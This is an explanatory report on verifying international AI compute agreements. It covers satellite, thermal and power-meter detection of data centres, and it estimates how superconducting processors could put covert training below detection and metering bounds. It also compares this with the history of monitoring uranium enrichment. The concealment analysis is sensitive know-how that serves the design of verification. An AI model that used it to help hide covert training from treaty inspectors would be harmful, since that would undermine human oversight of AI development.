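Aircraft can show in more detail whether a data centre is operating. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data-centre unit that was reportedly due to start in October 2025. Cooling units were installed across the roof, but all were cold, so SynMax concluded that the data-centre unit was not yet operating. SynMax and SatVu both sell such monitoring, and neither has published a test of how often its method would find a site whose location was unknown.

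Researchers outside these companies have only begun to study this. A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA-supported team that applies satellite data to health and air quality, examines thermal data from the Landsat 8 satellite for one large data centre in Atlanta. Landsat images are free and cover the whole world, but each thermal pixel is about 100 metres across, so a small building's heat is mixed with that of its surroundings.

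More frequent images would help a verifier tell whether a site runs around the clock. SatVu's method works day and night, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a planned group of satellites could image a site up to 20 times a day.

### Detection at 10 megawatts, 1 megawatt and 100 kilowatts

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a data centre's cooling equipment and electricity use become less distinctive as the site gets smaller. They count about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, compared with Scher and Thiergart's 1.3.

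| Site power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling equipment | Other sites with a similar steady load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
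| 100 kW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling equipment is large for a building of that size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is anomalous.

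Although only 3 percent of the smaller buildings have a cooling tower, that is still well over 100,000 buildings, because the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings and nearly all of them are in the smaller group. An analyst who looked only for a tower would therefore have far too many candidates. The analyst can distinguish a 10-megawatt data centre by the size of its towers, which stand in tall rows on the ground, whereas many commercial buildings have small units on the roof.

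Vendors' standard designs for 1-megawatt data centres use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on a roof or a concrete pad. About 3 percent of US commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, have central chillers. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits into a 12-metre container, and its outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning. Packaged air conditioners of this kind serve 43 percent of US commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million. Pictures from aircraft are sharper than satellite images but still show only the outside of a building, so they don't solve the problem of telling these data centres from other buildings with similar cooling equipment.

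Electricity records also become less useful as data centres draw less power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. An investigator could check a list of this length, even after adding factories and large hospitals. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 100 kilowatts, and the number above 1 megawatt must fall between their two estimates.

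Data centres are only a small share of the customers that draw about 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten write that the United States has millions of mid-size commercial customers among which such a load would not stand out. This must overstate how many draw 100 kilowatts continuously, because two million of them would use 200 gigawatts, more than the entire US commercial sector draws on average. The source they cite counts buildings by size and does not measure steady loads. But even a tenth as many customers would be far too many for inspectors to visit.

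Combining methods would narrow the search. An unusual electricity bill may flag a building that looks ordinary, and images may show unusual rooftop equipment on a building whose bill is normal for its type. However, unlike satellite images, electricity records require the cooperation of the utility or the state.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on one open-research analysis. With more effort, researchers might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. They do not think a verifier could rule out hidden sites with full confidence even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult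 to conceal.

### A 500-kilowatt superconducting machine on this scale

imec's projected stack would draw 500 kilowatts, a twentieth of the 10-megawatt floor. Two of the four data centres that Clymer's program missed were exactly this size. Judged by its power, the stack would resemble a site with about 500 H100s, somewhere between Koopmanschap and Barten's two smaller cases, though it would have the computing capacity of 20,000.

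This conclusion does not depend on imec's most favourable assumptions. If the junctions used seven times as much energy per switch, the stack would draw about 2.7 megawatts, still less than the largest site the program missed. Another megawatt for storage, networks and control computers would bring the total to 3.7 megawatts, in the range where Clymer had no examples. Hardware only about twice as efficient as the H100 would bring 20,000 H100-equivalents down to the 10-megawatt floor.

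A superconducting site could have much more computing power under the same floor. At imec's projected efficiency, 10 megawatts would power 20 stacks, equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. This estimate is based on a design study, and nobody has built such a stack.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents on 10 MW |
| --- | --- |
| H100 chips, at 1 kW each | 10,000 |
| Google's Omaha site as projected for 2028 | about 18,000 |
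| Hardware five times as efficient as the H100 | 50,000 |
| imec stacks, each with 1 MW of room-temperature equipment | about 130,000 |
| imec stacks alone | 400,000 |

The Omaha row scales down a much larger silicon site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. Computing per megawatt would rise about 2.7-fold in those two years as Google installs newer chips. The table adds 30 percent to the IT power for cooling and other overheads, which is the average in Epoch AI's survey.

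Ten of imec's stacks would match the Omaha site's present capacity while using about 5 megawatts. Epoch AI measures that capacity in 8-bit operations, but this makes little difference to the comparison, because imec's projected 8-bit speed is also equivalent to about 20,000 H100s per stack. A verifier can easily see the Omaha site's cooling towers from space, but it is unknown whether they would notice a 5-megawatt site, because a site of that size would fall in the gap in Clymer's sample.

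Some proposals for AI agreements assume that large amounts of computing are easy to notice. *Introducing Plan A*, published in July 2026, outlines an agreement between the United States and China. It argues that most existing AI chips are hard to hide because they are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The plan would trace the remaining chips through customer records. The electricity argument is sound for today's chips, but it would not apply to a site with the same computing capacity that drew a fortieth of the power.

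How much this matters depends on the compute threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in several proposals. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100-equivalents. Sites of this size are already far too small to detect when they use ordinary chips, so superconducting hardware would make little difference.

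Higher thresholds are more vulnerable to gains in efficiency. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit sites above 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is about the smallest site that today's methods can detect. Any gain in efficiency, including ordinary progress in silicon, would make such a site too small to detect. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets its upper limit ten times higher, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at that limit would draw roughly 100 megawatts with H100s and be easy to see, but only 2.5 megawatts with imec's stacks. Superconducting computers would therefore most weaken searches for sites between about 10,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents, because today's methods can find sites of that size built with H100s but would miss those built with the projected machine.

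### The search for a helium plant

A superconducting site might still stand out because of its refrigerator. Half a megawatt is an ordinary load, but few buildings have helium compressors, a liquefier and gas tanks. If a country had several hundred helium plants of this size, inspectors could visit all of them, which they could not do for every building with a chiller. The difficulty of finding the site would then depend more on how many buildings look like it than on how many customers use as much electricity.

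Some of this equipment is large enough to see from space. Each of SLAC's large gas tanks holds 110 cubic metres. A cylinder 3 metres wide and 16 metres long has about that volume and would measure roughly 6 by 32 pixels in a satellite image with 50-centimetre resolution. The image would not show whether the tank contained helium or another gas. The tanks for imec's stack would probably be smaller, because its refrigerator would be much smaller than SLAC's.

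The cooling equipment would be less distinctive than the tanks, because it would need to remove only 500 kilowatts of heat. Each fan on Google's cooling towers in Omaha can remove about 15 megawatts, thirty times as much. The superconducting site would need only a small cooling tower or a few air-cooled units, like those of a hotel or supermarket.

Thermal images would probably be more useful for checking a suspected helium plant than for finding one. SLAC's refrigerator hall would cover about 150 pixels at SatVu's resolution, but less than a fifth of one Landsat pixel. A warm compressor hall would show that the refrigerator was running, but not whether the computer was working.

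Vibration and noise could also help confirm a suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten mention seismic and acoustic sensors that pick up a data centre's compressors and fans, and helium compressors should produce similar signals. The sensors have to be near the site, so a verifier would need to know where to put them.

No published test seems to have measured how well analysts or software can find helium plants in satellite images. The closest work is *Aperture* (2026), which introduces a set of 800 satellite images of industrial sites in many countries. The set is meant for software that identifies a facility from its visible parts, such as tanks or towers, and their arrangement. A search for helium plants would need the same approach, but success with other industries would not show that it works for plants as small as the one imec's stack requires.

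Researchers could run such a test fairly easily, because laboratories such as CERN and SLAC publish the locations of their large helium plants. Smaller liquefiers at universities and gas suppliers would better match a 500-kilowatt machine. The test would also have to include ordinary factories and gas depots, to see how many an analyst would mistake for helium plants.

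## Power-meter tests at declared data centres

At a declared site, the verifier knows where the computer is and can choose where to put the meter. Several papers from 2026 examine what such a meter can reveal. All the tests used CMOS chips or simulations of data centres full of them, so any conclusion about superconducting machines is an extrapolation.

### Recognising AI training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip, using a probe clamped around its power cables. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models during training and inference (answering prompts), and 25 other tasks such as non-AI calculations. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models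 it had not been trained on.

Training is recognisable partly because each step ends by updating the model's weights, and inference has no such update. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip briefly draws less power. The classifier worked nearly as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could probably use a much slower recorder. But the method requires physical access to the chip's power cables. The probe also responds only to changes in current, so it cannot measure total energy.

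A meter on a whole site's supply needs less access, but it measures the combined power of thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and their power falls by roughly 30 percent during the exchange. In the simulation, inference has no such shared rhythm. A real run's rhythm drifts, for example when one slow chip holds up the others, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham used an algorithm that tracks the changes. On five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

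The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Other loads with a similar rhythm, including some kinds of inference and the chips' own power-management circuits, can cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements but had no recordings from a real multi-chip site to test it on.

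Deliberate disguise makes all these methods less reliable.

A classifier can also fail on hardware it wasn't trained on. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors built into the chips to recognise training with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine Nvidia chip models. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip usually stayed above 90 percent on another. Classifiers trained on consumer chips often fell below 50 percent on data-centre chips, although both kinds share a manufacturer and basic technology. A superconducting processor would differ far more, so a verifier would probably have to make new recordings on the machine itself.

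### How much computation a meter can exclude

A compute threshold also requires an estimate of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple model:

power = energy per operation × operation rate + overhead

The verifier sees only the total power, which includes overhead that does not depend on how fast the chips compute, such as idle draw and steady cooling. The energy per operation also varies, even on a single chip. In tests on an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to different amounts of computation.

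They assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared work by other means, and ask how much additional computing could have taken place without making the energy total suspicious. If energy is the only constraint, the answer is:

β_en = *h* × (*r*_hi − *r*_lo) / *r*_cov + Δ*E*₀ / (*r*_cov × *C*_max)

- β_en is the most hidden computation that the energy reading cannot exclude, as a fraction of *C*_max.
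- *C*_max is the number of operations the machine could perform during the measurement if it ran at full speed in the declared number format.
- *h* is the declared work as a fraction of *C*_max.
- *r*_hi and *r*_lo are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation.
- *r*_cov is the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation.
- Δ*E*₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy during the measurement.

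The first term covers uncertainty about the declared work. If the verifier must allow for operations that use a lot of energy, but the actual ones used little, the difference could have powered hidden operations. The second term covers uncertainty about overhead in the same way. Both terms are larger when hidden operations need little energy.

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. This gives a second limit, (1 − *h*) × γ, where γ is the peak speed of the hidden operations relative to the declared ones. The smaller of the two limits applies.

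For the A100, the cheapest hidden operation took 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could be anywhere in a range 41.2 watts wide. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, operations that cheap would draw about 159 watts. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity:

β_en ≈ 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / 159 ≈ 1.16

Meter readings therefore could not rule out hidden computation of up to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This figure can exceed 1 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations used to count *C*_max. It is a conservative upper limit, since one real workload may not combine all the worst values. Kimpson and colleagues confirmed experimentally that at least 0.41 times the capacity could go unnoticed.

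Additional checks can reduce the bound greatly. If the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy, the bound falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must be one of two realistic language-model calculations that have been measured, and to 0.059 if the verifier can also assume that the chip was never in its coldest idle state. But repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, and no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Without such a method, the bound stays at about 1.

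In the 0.059 case, about 70 percent of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. These figures are for single chips, measured by the chips' own sensors. A meter on the power feed would also record cooling and power-supply losses, which would widen the range of plausible overhead. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole site.

### A superconducting processor behind its refrigerator

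In a superconducting machine, nearly all the power could be overhead. No published test has applied the bound to one, but a rough calculation is possible for the 500-kilowatt stack that imec projects, with its cold load of 1 kilowatt. Suppose that the refrigerator runs steadily, as plants with fixed-output compressors do, and that the processor's draw swings by 30 percent, as in the simulated training runs. The site's power then changes by:

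300 W / 500,000 W = 0.06 percent

In the simulated silicon data centre, the same swing was about a fifth of the total.

Uncertainty about the overhead affects the bound on the amount of computation even more. One percent of the overhead is about 5 kilowatts, five times the whole cold load. Even if every watt of the cold load went into computing, the second term of the bound would be about 5, compared with 0.26 for the A100. That is above the capacity limit at every level of declared work, so the verifier could rule out only computing that exceeded the machine's spare capacity, which it could do without a site meter.

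An uncertainty of 1 percent in a refrigerator's power is not large. Cooling water that is 3 degrees warmer raises the minimum power by about 1 percent, according to the Carnot formula. A verifier could record the water temperature and correct for it, but would need to know the refrigerator's power to within about 0.05 percent to match the A100's overhead term.

Assuming that the whole cold load depends on computing overstates how much the load would vary. Based on imec's device figures, the heat from arithmetic would change by about 490 watts between idle and fully busy, which is 0.1 percent of the site's power. In an RSFQ machine with the same cold load, it would change by less than 20 watts.

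The result depends much more on how the refrigerator responds. If its power draw follows the cold load, each watt saved in the processor eventually lowers the site meter's reading by 500 watts. Long-term energy readings would then be very informative, although the liquid helium would smooth out the once-a-second rhythm in the refrigerator's draw. The table compares four arrangements, each with a 1-kilowatt cold load and a 1 percent uncertainty in the power of the rest of the site.

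| Arrangement | Site power | Effect of a 30% swing | Overhead term of the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady refrigerator, 500 W per watt removed | 500 kW | 0.06% | 5 |
| Steady refrigerator, 230 W per watt removed | 231 kW | 0.13% | 2.3 |
| First arrangement plus 1 MW of steady room-temperature equipment | 1.5 MW | 0.02% | 15 |
| Refrigerator power follows the cold load, 500 W per watt removed | 500 kW | 30%, if the change lasts | 0.01 |

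A larger machine would not improve these ratios, because its refrigerator would grow with it.

Room-temperature memory and electronics could make the signal weaker or stronger. If they drew a steady megawatt, they would make the processor's power swing even harder to detect, as in the third row. But if their draw rose by 10 percent whenever the processor was busy, site power would change by 100 kilowatts, more than 300 times the processor's own swing. The meter would then show clearly when the machine was working, but it would still be a poor measure of how much computing took place, because memory power depends on how much data moves, and a processor can perform many or few operations on each byte.

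Moving imec's main memory from 77 kelvin to room temperature would also add to the cold load. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) reports that one type of cable carrying 10 gigabits per second between 4 kelvin and room temperature brings in about 1.1 milliwatts of heat. Matching the bandwidth of the stack's planned memory link would take about 2.4 million of these cables, which would bring in about 2.7 kilowatts, nearly three times the projected cold load. Much of that heat would presumably flow whether or not the processor was working.

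Josephson-junction computers might undermine the search for a training rhythm less than they undermine the bound on computation. The search ignores constant power, so the verifier would need to know only how much the refrigerator's draw fluctuates from one second to the next, not its exact level. No published test seems to have looked for a 300-watt rhythm in a power reading that includes a helium plant. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a single A100's rhythm is very shallow, about 0.4 percent of its power, because the chip does not have to wait for others. A compact superconducting stack might also exchange data so quickly that its rhythm was weak, or too fast for the method they tested.

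### Meters closer to the processor

The verifier can exclude the refrigerator's electricity use by metering the processor's own supply. A 30 percent swing in the processor's power then changes the reading by 30 percent.

A test on silicon suggests how this might work without a library of known training runs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity (inference and idling) and set it to flag anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he had placed within periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

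This approach could suit superconducting hardware because the verifier would make the reference recordings on the machine itself. The recordings would have to cover every permitted activity. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the detector signalled an alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. A verifier should also occasionally run a known training job to confirm that the detector still responds.

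The meter itself would have to be different. A conventional chip receives a roughly constant voltage and draws more current when it works harder, which is why a current probe is enough. SFQ chips usually receive a constant current, so the voltage would carry the information. McDermott, Vavilov and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum-Classical Interface Based on Single Flux Quantum Digital Logic*, give the power of low-energy variants such as ERSFQ and eSFQ as:

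power = flux quantum × supply current × clock frequency

The voltage across the circuit is therefore the flux quantum times the clock frequency, which is only about 62 microvolts at 30 gigahertz. Resistance in the supply cables could easily produce a larger voltage, so the verifier would probably need separate sensing wires close to the chip. AQFP chips and imec's design use alternating current and would need a different kind of meter.

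The formula also depends on the clock frequency, not the number of useful operations, so a supply meter would show only how long the clock ran and therefore the most operations the chip could have performed. Power would follow activity more closely if engineers stopped the clock in parts of the chip that were not in use. *Implementation of Energy Efficient Single Flux Quantum (eSFQ) Digital Circuits* (2012) explains that this can cut the switching power of those parts to zero without losing their stored data.

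Real circuits don't follow the formula exactly. *xeSFQ* (2024) finds that ERSFQ circuits lose additional energy in the junctions that distribute the supply current, equal to about 16 percent of the switching loss in single gates and 72 percent in larger designs. A verifier would have to measure this loss on the actual chip. A meter on the supply of an ordinary RSFQ processor would help little, because the chip's power hardly changes with its workload.

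Data leaving the cold section may be easier to observe than the computing inside it. Mustafa and Köse describe output drivers, which amplify a superconducting chip's tiny pulses for conventional electronics. These drivers change their supply current by tens to hundreds of microamps, and researchers have decoded the transmitted bits by measuring the supply at room temperature, whereas standard SFQ circuits reveal much less. A verifier could use the same measurement of the drivers to detect when the processor was sending out results, but it could also expose the owner's data, so an agreement might have to restrict how finely the meter records.

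The verifier could also take measurements at the refrigerator. In a plant that keeps its load constant with an electric heater, a meter on the heater would show changes in the chips' heat that the site meter misses. In other plants, the verifier could measure how fast the liquid helium evaporates. One watt boils off about 0.05 grams a second, so a kilowatt would boil off roughly 50 grams a second. Such measurements would respond slowly and include heat leaking in from outside, but they would not depend on how efficiently the compressors ran.

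Inspectors at a declared site can also use methods that don't measure power. Kimpson and colleagues mention chip logs, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, staff interviews and whistleblower protection. Each requires some trust in the operator's hardware or staff. Inspectors could also ask the operator to repeat a sample of the declared work. With ordinary AI chips, the verifier could buy its own hardware for this check, but with the first superconducting machines it would probably have to use the operator's machine under supervision.

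## Uranium enrichment: a monitored technology that stopped needing much electricity

Nuclear monitors have already lost an energy signal of this kind. Enriching uranium, for reactor fuel or for weapons, means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 above the natural 0.7 percent. The large plants of the 1940s and 1950s used gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous amounts of electricity, and US intelligence analysts learned to estimate a plant's output from its power supply. Gas centrifuges later made it possible to do the same enrichment with about a fiftieth of the electricity.

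### Energy per unit of separative work

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant needs more of them to enrich more uranium, to enrich it further, or to leave less uranium-235 in the waste. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* estimates that a year's fuel for a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor takes about 140,000 SWU. It lists electricity use of about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 40 to 50 for centrifuges. ENEA, Italy's energy research agency, gives 2,400 to 2,500 and 50 to 60. Centrifuges therefore cut electricity use roughly 40- to 60-fold, somewhat more than the 25- to 40-fold gain that Snowcap and imec project for superconducting AI machines. Enriching the reactor's yearly fuel would take a steady 40 megawatts with diffusion and 0.8 megawatts with centrifuges.

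France switched from diffusion to centrifuges at a single site, Tricastin. According to La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, the old diffusion plant needed the output of three to four neighboring reactors of about 900 megawatts each. The centrifuge plant that replaced it was built for 7.5 million SWU a year, which takes about 43 megawatts at 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU. The switch cut the site's power demand by more than 98 percent, while its enrichment capacity fell by less than half.

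The Soviet Union converted four plants from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that their electricity use fell about tenfold while their capacity doubled or tripled, which means electricity use per SWU fell 20- to 30-fold. This is less than the full difference between the two processes, perhaps because centrifuges were already doing some of the enrichment when his comparison begins.

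### Estimates of Soviet diffusion plants from their power supply

A diffusion plant was conspicuous for its size and electricity use. The first, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was the largest industrial building in the world when it was built, according to IEER (2005), a US research institute, and the government chose the location partly for its electricity supply. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp as saying that the plant covered 44 acres under one roof and in 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

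CIA analysts treated a plant's output as proportional to its power use, the same assumption behind today's proposals for monitoring AI compute. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his colleague Charles Reeves applied it to the Urals. In 1958 Reeves found a Soviet magazine's censored photograph of the regional grid's control room, with a diagram of power stations and lines on the wall. He worked out what the symbols meant from about a hundred Soviet publications, the accounts of returned prisoners of war, and pictures taken by camera balloons. After eight months he concluded that the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. Photographs from a U-2 spy plane later showed that his estimate was about 10 percent too high.

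Reeves was measuring a plant the CIA had already located. Power was much less useful for finding one. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls the search for an atomic complex near Tomsk, in Siberia, which turned out to cover about 40 square miles and have a power station of some 400 megawatts. The U-2's best pictures covered a strip only five miles wide, so the analysts had to know where to send the plane. A German tailor who had been a prisoner there told them where he had seen 12,000 convicts go to work behind a fence. A fur hat from another former resident carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. The U-2 photographed the complex in August 1957, where the tailor had said it was.

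The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a search of satellite photographs for new industry that would explain the large amount of power in one area. The analysts found none in the parts that were free of cloud. Modern satellites cover far more ground, but an unexplained supply of power still doesn't show which building uses it.

Less has been published about heat. Lowenhaupt hoped that U-2 pictures would show how much cooling water a plant used, as well as its power supply and size. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* cites a 1945 letter in which the Soviet project's scientific director worried that steam from cooling towers would give away the first plutonium complex.

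By 1965, Bukharin writes, US intelligence knew the power inputs of the Soviet diffusion plants fairly accurately, but its estimates of how much enrichment they achieved per kilowatt-hour, and therefore of their production, were very uncertain. A verifier who metered an unfamiliar superconducting computer would likewise know its energy use but not how much computation it did per kilowatt-hour.

### The switch that US intelligence missed

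The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957, at the same Urals site Reeves was studying, and completed an industrial one there between 1962 and 1964. In a July 1964 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, because the diffusion complex was so large that there seemed to be no need for another method.

The analysts knew about the Soviet centrifuge research but missed its use on an industrial scale. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) recounts that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on the Soviet centrifuges as a prisoner, briefed US officials in Washington in 1957. The Soviet Union installed many of the centrifuges inside existing diffusion halls, so the buildings showed little sign of the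 change. It kept the change secret for more than 30 years.

Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, provides figures that show how far wrong a power-based estimate could have gone. He estimates that the Soviet plants had produced about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987, about 70 percent of it with centrifuges. At 50 and 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU:

centrifuges: 280 million SWU × 50 kWh = 14 billion kWh

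diffusion: 120 million SWU × 2,500 kWh = 300 billion kWh

Centrifuges would have done 70 percent of the work with less than 5 percent of the electricity. An analyst who knew the total electricity use exactly, but assumed that diffusion did all the work, would have calculated 126 million SWU, less than a third of Podvig's figure. The early centrifuges probably used more energy than modern ones, so the real error might have been somewhat smaller.

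All of this happened at sites the United States had already found. By 1965 it had used satellites and spy planes to identify every Soviet centre for producing weapons material. But it lost the ability to tell from outside how much a known site could produce.

### Natanz and Fordow

Small centrifuge plants created a second problem, because a country could now enrich uranium at a site too small to find. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a small plant would need 4 megawatts, against hundreds or thousands for diffusion, and would be "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". Later estimates are lower. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, puts a small plant's power use at about 200 kilowatts, less than that of many supermarkets and hospitals, and its area at about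 500 square metres. Habib considers such a plant very hard to find in satellite images.

Iran's plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named the site. Habib takes this as evidence that satellite monitoring depends on other information about where to look. Western intelligence services may have known of Natanz earlier, and how the group learned of it is still disputed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first saw the plant in February 2003, while it was still under construction. Iran then acknowledged that its centrifuge programme dated from 1985, so the programme had stayed out of public view for about 17 years.

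Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom, came to light sooner. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. US officials said they had followed the site for several years. Satellite images the IAEA later examined showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. When inspectors arrived in October 2009, Iran had not installed any centrifuges. The governments have not published what first drew their attention to the mountain, so we can't tell how much satellites contributed compared with informants or intercepted messages.

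Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. If each drew 200 watts, Habib's estimate for a somewhat more advanced model, the centrifuges would need about 600 kilowatts, close to the 500 kilowatts of imec's projected superconducting stack. Fordow was found before it began to operate, but probably not by its electricity use, and several intelligence services were already watching Iran closely.

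### What replaced the power signal

Informants mattered throughout, from the tailor at Tomsk to the opposition group that named Natanz. A verifier can protect and reward people who come forward, but can't predict when they will or know how many hidden sites had nobody willing to talk.

Equipment purchases offered a more systematic lead. Pakistan built its enrichment plant at Kahuta with equipment bought from foreign suppliers and designs that A. Q. Khan stole from a Dutch plant in the 1970s. According to the National Security Archive, the United States and its allies made a half-hearted effort to interfere because Cold War priorities came first. Khan later supplied other countries. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later.

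Tracking purchases works only while a country has to buy from abroad. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues from the history of about twenty national programmes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s and says that non-proliferation should now focus on why states want weapons.

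Environmental sampling works because enrichment handles a physical substance. After the 1991 Gulf War, laboratory analysis of samples helped expose an Iraqi enrichment programme that earlier inspections had missed. IAEA samples taken at Natanz in 2003 contained particles of highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations. The agency later found that most of these particles had probably arrived on second-hand equipment from Pakistan, so they revealed more about Iran's suppliers than about what Iran had produced.

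Sampling works far better for checking a suspect building than for searching a country, because centrifuge plants release very little. Kemp's *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) suggested looking for the factories that prepare the uranium instead of the centrifuges. By the time of his review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), he doubted the whole approach. He found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system and expected long-term verification to depend on other methods.

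Inspections have the best record, at least at sites inspectors know about. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) concludes that existing methods can verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared stocks and production could still exist. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the treaties' record. The IAEA's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier to inspect suspect sites. National intelligence agencies often supply the tips about such sites.

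Baker counts no known major failures for the strengthened system. This is compatible with Kemp's pessimism about detecting hidden plants, because Baker's count includes only violations that have come to light, and a plant that nobody has found would not appear in it. The system also faced only a few known attempts at serious violation, so its record is weaker evidence of success than it seems.

### How far the comparison holds for computing

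Centrifuges worked in large numbers before they spread, whereas nobody has built a superconducting AI machine. There is some reason for caution about this difference, because public evidence can lag well behind a secret programme. In 1960, three years after the Soviet pilot plant had started up, the Union Carbide study found no indication that anyone had run even two linked centrifuges.

But a secret superconducting machine would be far harder to develop than a secret centrifuge plant. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people built and ran a group of linked centrifuges within 15 months. imec's design would need about 120,000 chips, by Holmes's count, and a manufacturing process that does not yet exist. It would also need a helium refrigerator, which stands out in a way that no auxiliary equipment in a centrifuge plant does. Kemp proposed looking for the uranium supply, and the closest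 parallel here would be looking for the chip factory.

AI training would be harder to monitor than uranium enrichment because computation leaves no material trace that inspectors could find in dust or on clothing. Inspectors can also measure how much enriched uranium a country holds, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. Verifiers could count the hardware but not the output, so they would have to rely more on informants, purchase records and inspections than they did for enrichment.

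Missing a small site would also matter more for enrichment than for AI. A single small centrifuge plant can support a weapons programme, so the IAEA has to worry about sites that draw a few hundred kilowatts, whatever the technology. An AI agreement can set its threshold high enough that missing one site with modest computing capacity would matter little.

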